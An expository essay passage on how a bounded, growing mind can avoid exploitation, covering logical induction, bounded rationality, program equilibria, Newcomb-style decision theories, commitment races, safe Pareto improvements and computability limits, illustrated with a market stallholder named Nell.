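Suppose the mind considers a new claim every day from a class in which half the claims prove true, and no efficient method can tell in advance which half. Claims that some extremely remote digit of π is even are probably like this. The mind prices a share in each claim at 40 cents, and a share pays $1 if its claim proves true. Once 1,000 of a trader's shares have been settled, it has spent $400 on them and collected about $500.

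But a trader that bought every day might not count as exploiting the mind, because its possible losses would grow without limit. Suppose the proof that settles the claim from day *n* appears on day 2*n*. By day 1,000, the trader has made about $50 on 500 settled shares but spent $200 on 500 unsettled ones. No proof has yet ruled out that all the unsettled shares are worthless, which would leave the trader $150 down. By day 10,000, the worst case is a loss of $1,500.

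The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof avoids this by never holding more than one unsettled share. It may still have bad luck early on, but because half the claims prove true in the long run, its losses are limited while its gains can grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep underpricing these claims by 10 cents, and its prices for new ones must approach 50 cents. Those prices may still drop to 40 cents a thousand times, as long as the drops eventually stop.

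The trader's caution makes it slow. It buys on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it takes more than a million days to settle 20 shares, on which it makes about $2. A cleverer trader could hold more shares as its profits grew, but Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their traders to make the proofs easy.

The mind learns to price claims accurately before their proofs appear, both in this example and more generally. If an efficient method generates a list of theorems, the price of the *n*-th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long its proof takes to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the mind to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. The mind avoids losing money by becoming better at mathematics, so it gains counting-up coherence along with counting-down coherence.

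### How close is the mind on any given day?

A logical inductor is perfectly coherent in the limit. The price of each claim converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. If the prices of a claim and its negation kept adding up to $1.20, a trader could sell both every day and make 20 cents each time.

On any given day, though, the mind can still be exploited. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, only finitely many claims have a price above zero at any time. For infinitely many others, both the claim and its negation cost nothing, so anyone could buy the two and be sure of a dollar. No trader in the pool takes this profit because none deals in those claims yet. The algorithm will eventually correct the prices of any particular pair, but infinitely many pairs will always remain uncorrected.

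Nor can we say in general how long a correction takes. Suppose a program could give us deadlines for any provable claim, such as a day after which its price would stay above 99 cents and another after which it would stay above 99.9 cents. We could then find out whether any claim was provable by looking for a proof while checking the price against the deadlines. If the claim had a proof, we'd find it. If not, its price would settle somewhere below $1 and eventually be too low at one of the deadlines. Logicians have shown that no program can determine whether every claim is provable, so no program can give us the deadlines.

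This rules out a rate that covers all provable claims, but narrower classes of claims could still have useful rates. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how the speed of convergence trades off against computing time. They call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about. *ARCHES* adds that the theory doesn't effectively estimate how much computation a mind needs for a given task. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, still presents the original criterion as a precise way for a bounded agent to update its confidence while it waits for proofs.

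### Stronger opponents

Some logical inductors can resist traders whose computing time grows faster than any power of *n*. According to an online note, *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, we can turn a logical inductor into one that resists exponential-time traders by using only its prices from certain days, spaced further and further apart. So a mind can protect itself from stronger opponents by thinking for much longer between bets, but an opponent who doesn't have to wait for it may still win.

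Some opponents can beat any mind that posts exact prices. Consider the claim "today's price for this claim is below 50 cents". At a price of 49 cents, the claim is true and a buyer makes 51 cents. At 50 cents, it is false and a seller makes 50 cents. An opponent who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above therefore makes at least 50 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this opponent by requiring orders to change gradually as the price changes. Such a trader buys less and less as the price rises towards 50 cents, so the mind can protect itself by keeping the price very close to 50 cents.

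*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) applies a related limit, which it credits to Gold, to traders who try to learn how a market works from its history. The learner sees a growing sequence of 0s and 1s and keeps guessing which program produces it. For every learner that is itself an algorithm, some program produces a sequence on which the learner never settles on a correct answer, so no computable mind can work out every computable world. However, a mind can predict well without identifying the right program, and a sequence that defeats one learner may be easy for another.

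### From beliefs to decisions

Nell also has to decide what to do. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) say she can't just use a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected utility, because she would need to know what would happen if she chose options that she won't choose. Their theory uses only the rewards an agent actually gets.

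In each round, the agent picks one of a finite number of options and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates aren't higher on average than its rewards.
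- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The agent can go on rejecting it only if its record, the total of rewards minus promises in these tests, falls without limit.

Suppose Nell earns 0.5 a day and estimates 0.5. One hypothesis recommends a different supplier and promises 0.7, but on test days she earns 0.6. After 100 tests its record, the total she earned minus the total it promised, is −10, and she can keep rejecting it if later tests go the same way. Another hypothesis recommends the same supplier but promises only 0.59. Its record rises, so she eventually has to stop rejecting it and raise her estimate to at least 0.59. Since her estimates can't stay above her rewards, she then has to earn that much on average.

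Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet both requirements. In every round, the algorithm holds an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts. The winner pays its bid and receives what the agent earns, so a hypothesis that overestimates rewards runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances so that it can bid again later.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if one option always guarantees a certain reward, and an efficient method can identify the option and the guarantee, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. A swindler therefore can't keep such an agent below what it could get by walking away. As with logical induction, though, the agent may lose a lot while it learns. They say that no theory could determine the best way to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept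 on a famous unproved conjecture.

Another of their theorems shows why protection always depends on the opponent's computing power. Apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit can't itself run within that limit. If it could, one of the hypotheses could compute what the agent would choose, recommend something else and promise a higher reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never show that the promise was false. But the agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it covers, so however powerful a mind becomes, it can cover all hypotheses that take slightly less time to run than it does, though never all those that take as long.

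For some problems, even unlimited knowledge would not be enough. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first and 0 if it picks the second. An agent that knew it would pick the first would switch to the second, and one that knew it would pick the second would switch to the first. So an agent that doesn't randomise can't both know everything and always choose the better option, which makes the usual ideal contradictory here, not just hard to reach. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

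Their theory has a serious gap as an account of exploitation, because it considers only the reward in the current round. In Nell's place, an agent of this kind would learn to pay off the thugs, and it could meet both requirements while its payments attracted more threats. (Two such agents can learn to cooperate with each other, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.)

### Do these results favour convergence or endless improvement?

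A logical inductor gets as close as you like to the right price for any provable claim, but it never finishes correcting all its prices. Suppose a mind takes up *n* new claims on day *n* and needs ten days to price each one properly. The number of badly priced claims keeps growing, but their share of the total shrinks, from 955 of 5,050 claims (19%) on day 100 to 9,955 of 500,500 (2%) on day 1,000. If the total number of claims doubled every ten days instead, half of them would always be badly priced. Coherence in the limit is compatible with both cases, so we can't infer from it whether a growing mind will look more coherent from one year to the next.

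The results also support the idea of a single ideal less than the word "converge" suggests. If a claim can be neither proved nor disproved, a logical inductor's final price for it is between $0 and $1 and has to fit with its other prices, but the criterion doesn't determine the exact price. Something similar happens with the universal predictors of Solomonoff induction. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that a universal predictor's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, but that for any two universal predictors of a certain kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

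Some attractive features of an ideal mind conflict with each other. It seems reasonable that a mind that confirms more and more cases of a general claim, and will eventually confirm every case, should approach certainty that the claim is true. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this for every such claim and also be coherent in the limit. Their algorithm is coherent in the limit, so it doesn't approach certainty for every such claim.

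A mind on a fixed machine has a more definite ideal. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss an older proposal by Stuart Russell and others, under which a mind is boundedly optimal if it runs the best program in some limited set. For example, there are finitely many programs of up to eight megabytes, so at least one is the best for a given set of tasks and way of scoring them. That program may be hopelessly difficult to find, but it remains the best as long as the size limit, tasks and scoring stay the same. If a mind keeps adding memory, each upgrade enlarges the set of programs it could run, so its ideal can change.

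These theorems also leave out much of what real minds must do to grow. tsvibt, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, distinguishes inventing new ideas from shifting confidence among existing ones. He associates the first with counting-up coherence and the second with counting-down coherence. The algorithm never has to invent anything, because every efficient trader is already on its list. Nell has no such list, so she has to think of an idea before she can find out whether it would save her money.

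## Is there one best way to deal with other agents?

Even if Nell had consistent preferences and accurate prices, her best choice would often depend on what other people chose. Some people expect capable minds to stop making bad moves in games, meaning any situation where each player's result depends on everyone's choices. Avoiding bad moves is a target for growing minds only if there is a fact about which moves are bad.

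Omar, who sells flowers, and Nell both want the corner pitch on Saturdays. If both yield, they share it and each gets 3. If only one yields, that person gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither yields, they argue until the customers leave, and both get 0. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In one equilibrium of Chicken, Nell stands firm and Omar yields. Omar's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if he stood firm, and Nell's would fall from 4 to 3 if she yielded. A second equilibrium has the roles reversed, and in a third each player tosses a coin to decide and gets 2 on average. If Nell and Omar each play their part in the equilibrium they like best, both stand firm and get nothing.

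Suppose Nell meets a different stallholder every Saturday, and a share *f* of them stand firm. She averages 4(1 − *f*) if she stands firm and 3(1 − *f*) + *f* if she yields, so standing firm is better only when *f* is below a half. If 20% of the stallholders stand firm, she averages 3.2 by standing firm and 2.6 by yielding, but if 80% do, she averages 0.8 and 1.4. Tossing a coin to decide always gives her an average between the two, so none of these policies is best against every population.

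Nell would do better if she could predict who was going to stand firm. She could yield to those people and stand firm against the rest, which would earn her 3.4 in the first population and 1.6 in the second. But if the others could predict her equally well, they'd see that she yields to anyone who stands firm. They'd all stand firm, and she'd get 1 every week.

A growing mind should still stop making dominated moves, such as going home and earning nothing, which is always worse than yielding. But standing firm and yielding are each the right choice against some opponents.

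### Programs that can read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one move does dominate the other. Suppose Nell and Omar can each sweep the aisle they share (cooperate) or leave the mess (defect). They get 2 each if both sweep and 1 each if neither does. If only one sweeps, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. They play once and never meet again. Each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with 1 instead of 2.

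Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this game between computer programs that can read each other's source code. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither can gain by submitting something else, because the remaining CliqueBot would then defect. The two programs are therefore in a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. But this cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one program's code, which doesn't change how the program works but makes the other program defect because the two are no longer exact copies.

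Barasz and colleagues' FairBot is more flexible. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that both find their proofs and cooperate, even though it might seem equally consistent for both to defect. This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the argument that two FairBots are in equilibrium. A player who replaced one of them with a program that defects would get 1 instead of 2.

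FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot misses the chance to get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot takes that chance, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, yet people don't infect their friends in return.

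Another program, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. The table gives the score of the program on the left against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

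PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against every opponent except TrollBot, which rewards CooperateBot for cooperating unconditionally. No program can avoid this kind of problem completely, because someone could always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues don't expect TrollBots to arise naturally, and they think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents it might actually meet.

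Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This is easy to achieve, since even DefectBot, which always defects, meets the standard. Their achievement is to combine it with cooperation among programs that aren't copies of each other. This requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly enormous computations, and they claim only that it is possible, not that it is practical. They also leave open what to do in games with several reasonable outcomes, where programs like FairBot still have to bargain over which one to choose.

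### When others predict you

People predict each other even though they can't read each other's source code. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque. She has already put $1,000,000 in it if she expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected you to take both.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. The predictor has already left, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque one. Evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do that average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the dispute as one about how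 your decisions should affect which outcomes you expect.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third theory. They argue that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in someone else's accurate model of the agent. If the agent's procedure were to output "take both", the predictor would have foreseen that, so the agent should take one box.

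Functional and evidential decision theory disagree about Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if you'll pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can't make you pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you're lying. Once you're in the city, paying doesn't cause anything good and isn't evidence of anything good, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend keeping the money, while functional decision theory recommends paying. Anyone who can foresee that they'll keep the money can't honestly promise to pay. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the driver misjudges honest and dishonest people equally often, those who wouldn't pay lose $990,000 on average and those who would pay lose about $11,000.

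It also implies different advice for Nell about the man who threatens to do $200 of damage unless she pays him $20. Suppose he threatens her every week if he expects her to pay, but only in some weeks if he expects her to refuse. If he always carries out his threats against people who refuse, she does better by refusing as long as he threatens her in fewer than 10% of weeks. If he's too foolish or angry to care what she'll do, the same theory implies that she should pay.

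Defenders of causal decision theory reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. They admit that no theory does best in all settings, because someone could always punish agents for following it. They claim only that their own theory seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do in the problem. They don't have a precise definition of fairness, or a satisfactory account of how an agent should imagine its own decision procedure giving a different output when that output may be logically impossible.

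Causal decision theory still has a problem by its own followers' standards. Suppose Death will come tomorrow to whichever of two cities he has predicted you'll be in, and you can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which he can't predict. Letting the coin choose your city gives you a 50% chance of surviving. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal decision theorist turns it down because she evaluates each city as if Death's location didn't depend on her choice, and so acts as if her chances were already at least 50%. They say this kind of mistake can be turned into a money pump, but they don't construct one.

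### What would a causal decision theorist become?

If causal decision theory loses money, a growing mind that follows it has a reason to change, but it needn't become a functional decision theorist. Suppose Nell follows causal decision theory, and on Tuesday she gets a chance to rewrite how she makes decisions. On Friday, two predictors will each offer her Newcomb's problem. One studied her on Monday and has already filled its boxes, and the other will study her on Wednesday.

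She becomes someone who takes one box from Wednesday's predictor, because that change would cause the predictor to put in the million. It wouldn't affect Monday's boxes, which are already full or empty, so she keeps her rule of taking both from Monday's predictor. She can expect about $1,000,000 from Wednesday's predictor and about $1,000 from Monday's, whereas a lifelong functional decision theorist could expect about $1,000,000 from each.

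Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a successor of this kind. It acts as if it controls only things that are both logically connected to its decisions and causally downstream of its creation. Any agents it builds use the moment of its creation as their cutoff too. However hard Nell thought on Thursday, she still wouldn't count Monday's prediction among the things she could affect. Two minds could therefore both be content with how they make decisions and still disagree forever, because they had different starting points.

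One participant in online debates about decision theory thinks this difference could leave the successor with almost nothing. Suppose Nell must propose how to split $10 with another agent, and both get nothing if it refuses. Before she rewrites herself, the other agent works out how she reasons and decides to refuse any offer below $9.99. She sees no way for her rewriting to cause it to change its mind, so she leaves herself willing to offer $9.99 and keep a cent. Others have replied that the agent would have to know her history, which she might hide, and that how she rewrites herself would depend on which opponents she expected to meet.

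### Racing to commit

Nell can win at Chicken by making herself unable to yield, as long as Omar finds out before he chooses. In the version with cars, a driver might throw the steering wheel out of the window. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences can end up racing to make such commitments. He calls them bullies, because they'll threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. The order in which agents commit matters less than who learns of the other's commitment before making their own.

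Disaster follows if two agents commit to incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both might do this before either notices the other's commitment.

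Agents that are committed to fairness can still fight if they define it differently. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit to punishing bullies, where one defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Say Nell and Omar are dividing a ten-hour day at the corner pitch. She makes $10 an hour there, while he makes $20 an hour but sells out after five hours. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets five hours, which earns her $50 and him $100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could make with the whole day to themselves. That maximum is $100 for both, so Nell gets six hours and forty minutes, and they make about $67 each. If she insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and he insists on the Nash split, each thinks the other is greedy, and their demands add up to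 eleven hours and forty minutes of a ten-hour day.

Kokotajlo argues that cleverness may not prevent this. Agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has an incentive to commit first, perhaps before it is clever enough to choose well. He also expects commitments to be easier for AI systems than for people, because an AI system can alter its own code. He isn't certain that this is a big problem.

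The numbers from Chicken suggest why intelligence alone wouldn't solve it. Suppose the probability that Omar has secretly committed to standing firm is *p*. If he hasn't, he'll yield to a commitment from Nell and share the pitch if she makes none. Committing then earns her 4(1 − *p*), and waiting to see what he has done earns her 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. These are the same sums as before, so the choice of whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken, and committing is better for her only if *p* is below a half.

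One proposed solution is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. If Nell thinks $5 of $10 is fair and Omar demands $6, she could accept 80% of the time. He'd average $4.80, less than he'd get by asking for $5, so he has no reason to demand more if he knows her policy. If he sincerely believes $6 is fair and won't take less, they lose the money only 20% of the time. A commenter on DiGiovanni's agenda expects smart agents to solve the problem with a policy like this. DiGiovanni replies that the other side may already have committed to a demand because it expected a different policy.

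*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents avoid working out what others will do until they've made their own commitments. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

### Sticking to the plan you would have made

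An updateless agent follows the overall plan that would have seemed best given its beliefs before it learned anything. It doesn't reconsider the plan when it learns more, but the plan can specify different actions for different evidence, as when someone plans to carry an umbrella if it rains. An updateless hitchhiker pays the driver because the best plan was to be someone who pays.

Some people hope this would end commitment races, since an updateless agent doesn't need to rush to bind itself. But Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and those commitments are only as good as the beliefs behind them. Suppose Nell thinks 90% of stallholders will yield if they can tell that she never does, and 10% are stubborn and never yield. She also thinks they'd all stand firm if she were willing to yield. So she expects to earn 3.6 on average by never yielding and 1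 by being willing to yield. If 90% turn out to be stubborn, never yielding earns her only 0.4 on average, but an updateless Nell may stick to it. She could have planned to yield if she saw evidence that most of them were stubborn, but then the others would have had a reason to fake that evidence.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, address the related problem that a bounded mind may never have thought of a possibility that would have changed its plan. They propose that when it does think of one, it should work out what its original beliefs should have been had it been aware of that possibility all along, and then use those beliefs to reconsider its plan. This would let Nell reconsider if the idea of stubborn stallholders had never occurred to her, but not if she had always given them a 10% chance and then learned that they were common.

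In a reply to a reader, they accept that an agent can reserve some probability for possibilities it hasn't thought of, which might prevent some bad commitments. But the agent would still have to decide what to do once it thought of a specific one. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also argues for the open-minded approach. This approach makes updatelessness more sensible for a mind that is still growing, but it also weakens the mind's commitments. If an opponent knows that new ideas can release Nell from her plan, the opponent has a reason to present her with some. Two agents who begin with different beliefs can also still follow plans that conflict.

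### Making conflict cheaper

Another approach keeps the agents' demands the same but reduces what they lose when those demands clash. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the agents would otherwise have played, so they don't need to agree on what would have happened.

An early version of the idea used surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose Nell has an old sign worth $5, and she changes herself so that she'll pay to protect it just as readily as she'd pay to protect her stall. The man who threatens her finds the sign easier to smash, so he threatens that instead. If he carries out one threat in ten, the smashing now costs her an average of 50 cents per threat instead of $20.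 This protects her from losing the stall but not from extortion, because she still pays him as much as before.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a method that works for Nell and Omar's game of Chicken. They agree to share the pitch every week, which earns them 6 between them, more than any other outcome. Before they open, each writes "firm" or "yield" on a slip of paper, and they divide the money so that each gets what those choices would have earned in the original game. Whatever is left goes to an outside bettor, who has paid them a fixed price in advance. If the bettor expects each of them to write "firm" half the time, the leftover money is worth 2 on average. Suppose the bettor pays that much and they split it equally:

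| Nell's slip | Omar's slip | Nell ends with | Omar ends with | Bettor receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yield | yield | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| firm | yield | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| yield | firm | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| firm | firm | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Whatever they write, each ends up with 1 more than in the original game. They have the same reasons as before to write "firm" or "yield", so each should expect the other to play as before. If each writes "firm" half the time, they average 3, as much as if they had shared the pitch every week. The scheme requires that the bettor can't influence what they write and that they make no other commitments before the sale. The price also mustn't change their beliefs about each other, which a third party can ensure by keeping it secret until they've played.

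Payments between Nell and Omar alone wouldn't be enough in this game, but they are in many others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player, and found that allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. For example, Nell and Omar might each demand 1.50 of the bettor's 2, which would leave them bargaining again, though over smaller stakes.

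Making conflict less harmful may also encourage people to demand more. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to agree to an improvement only if being willing to take part doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that keep their original demands but renegotiate if those demands would lead to a bad outcome for everyone. DiGiovanni thinks AI systems will probably use safe improvements by default, but that the systems or their developers might rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, a strict rule against an AI system changing its values could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal.

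### Which choices remain open?

Growth should remove several kinds of mistake. A more capable Nell would stop choosing dominated moves, predict others better, and notice more deals that leave everyone better off. She'd also stop giving in to threats that people make only because they expect her to give in. These improvements don't depend on the other side's idea of fairness.

How much an agent should demand, when it should stop thinking and commit, and which notion of fairness it should insist on all depend on what others have already decided. Thinking longer can even leave the agent worse off if it gives someone else time to commit.

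Suppose that in Nell's town, whoever arrives first on Saturday stands firm and the other yields. Nobody wastes the morning arguing, and if each is first half the time, each averages 2.5. Anyone who broke the rule would do worse. A late arrival who stood firm, for example, would get 0 instead of 1. In the next town, the older stallholder stands firm, which works just as well. If Nell moves there and arrives first one Saturday, she should still yield to an older stallholder, even if her old town's rule seems obvious to her. A more capable Nell might learn the new rule in a single morning, but she couldn't have worked it out before she got there.

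## Can a mind reach the point where no problem defeats it?

Nell gave up on her accounts too early, since in another hour she would have found that the supplier had charged her twice. But persistence doesn't always help. Suppose she wants to lay out 37 melons in several equal rows, with more than one melon in each. She can't, because 37 is a prime number, and a cleverer Nell couldn't either. She could find out how many cherries her customers ate last year by collecting and counting the stones, but that would take months, far longer than the answer is worth. Last spring she tried to grow figs on her roof and stopped after several failures. The figs were worth trying, but she may well have been right to stop.

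A mind that never gave up would spend its life on problems that aren't worth solving. A more sensible ideal is a mind that solves every problem worth solving and drops the others at the right time.

### When to stop trying

Say Nell's method for growing figs has an even chance of suiting her roof. If it does, she has a 20% chance of success each month, and otherwise she has none. Success is worth 100 to her, and each month of trying is worth −6. The first month gives her a 10% chance of success, which is worth 10 on average, so she should try.

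Each failure is evidence against the method. If a good method fails in the first month 80% of the time and a bad one always does, one failure lowers the probability that the method is good from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. After *n* failures, the probability is 0.8ⁿ/(1 + 0.8ⁿ).

| Failed months so far | Probability that the method is good | Chance of success next month | Average value of next month | Cost |
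| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% | 8.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8% | 7.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% | 6.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8% | 5.8 | 6 |

She should stop after four failed months, because another month would, on average, lose her more than it gains, and further failures would only make the later months worse. She gains 8.7 on average by trying for up to four months, compared with 4 if she always quits after one month. If she tries for up to a year, she loses 3.4 on average.

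When she stops, there's still a 29% chance that the method is good and that she would eventually have succeeded. If that later turns out to be true, it doesn't mean she was wrong to stop. So it can be hard to tell from the outside whether a mind got stuck or stopped at the right time.

Suppose that two years later she hears of another method. It also has an even chance of suiting her roof, but if it does, it has a 40% chance of succeeding each month. The first month of trying is now worth 20, so she should take up figs again. If this method also fails for four months, she should stop again. Better methods keep giving a growing mind reason to return to old problems, but it also takes up new ones, so it may always have a long list of solvable problems that it has rightly abandoned.

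### Problems without a general solution

Some limits remain however much computation a mind uses. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a checker. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is therefore wrong about at least one program.

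This rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so we may still be able to find out whether any particular program halts. The result also depends on programs having unlimited memory. A program with 300 bits of memory and no outside input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so if it's still running after that many steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will run forever. We could settle the question by running it for that many steps, but that would take far too long to be practical.

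Turing's theorem still limits a growing mind if one program could reproduce everything the mind learns and becomes, because the theorem applies to that program. Such a mind can do a little better if it may change its answers. It could start by answering that every program runs forever, then correct itself whenever it sees one stop. It would eventually have the right answer about each program, but it could never learn from this method which of its remaining "runs forever" answers were final.

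Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, sets a limit on proof. It covers any consistent theory that includes basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers and has axioms that a program can list. Each of these theories leaves at least one claim about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel's own version assumed slightly more than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser later showed that consistency is enough.)

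For theories that prove only truths, Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem. If such a theory could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops, we could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for that proof. Another theory may prove what this one can't, so the theorem doesn't imply that some truth is beyond every theory. It also doesn't cover all of mathematics, since a standard theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication can settle every claim it can express.

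Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, from 1967, shows that some solvable problems have no fastest program. For any speed-up that a program can calculate, such as from 2ᵗ steps to *t* steps, there is a solvable yes-or-no problem where every program that solves it can be replaced by another with at least that speed-up on all but finitely many inputs. Where one program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, a second may take 1,000. A third program improves on the second by at least the same speed-up, though possibly only on larger inputs.

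Such a problem has no best method, so a mind could keep improving at it forever. But Blum designed these problems to prove his theorem, and many familiar problems aren't like them. For example, any program that adds two numbers has to read their digits, and the method children learn at school takes only a few steps per digit, so it can't be made much faster. Even for Blum's problems, the theorem doesn't show how to find the faster programs. Blum later showed that no mechanical procedure can turn every program for a problem into a much faster one.

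### Methods that always work eventually

Other results support the idea that one fixed method could be enough. In the 1970s Leonid Levin described a universal search for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they print. A program *L* bits long gets about one step in every 2ᴸ. If some program of that length can find and check a solution in *t* steps, the search takes at most about 2ᴸ × *t* steps.

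The factor 2ᴸ doesn't grow with the problem. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors because they want to know how quickly running times grow, and by that measure Levin's search is as fast as any method. But 2ᴸ is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10²⁴⁰ for an 800-bit program, which is only a hundred characters of text.

In 2002, Marcus Hutter published a more general algorithm that works for any well-defined problem, even when answers are hard to check. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the program with the best guarantee found so far. On large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the best guarantee allows, plus the time needed to work out the guarantees. Finding the proof also adds a constant to the running time, which roughly doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a one-page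 proof of about 24,000 bits, the constant has more than 7,000 digits.

Hutter's result is compatible with Blum's theorem. Some of the ever faster programs for Blum's problems must lack either the kind of proof Hutter's algorithm needs or a running-time bound that is quick to compute.

These constants are so large because the algorithms start without useful ideas. Suppose a solution takes 800 bits to describe from scratch but only 30 bits in terms of concepts the mind has already learned. Using those concepts reduces Levin's factor from 10²⁴⁰ to about a billion. A mind could therefore use the same search method all its life and still get almost all its speed from its concepts.

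### Adding assumptions

When a theory can't prove a truth, we can add that truth as an axiom. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) describes a systematic way to do this. We start with a suitable theory of arithmetic and add the claim that it's consistent. By another of Gödel's theorems, the original theory couldn't prove this claim, so the new theory is strictly stronger. We then add the claim that the new theory is consistent, and keep repeating this step. A stage called ω comes after all the finite stages and combines them. The next stage, ω + 1, adds the claim that the combination is consistent.

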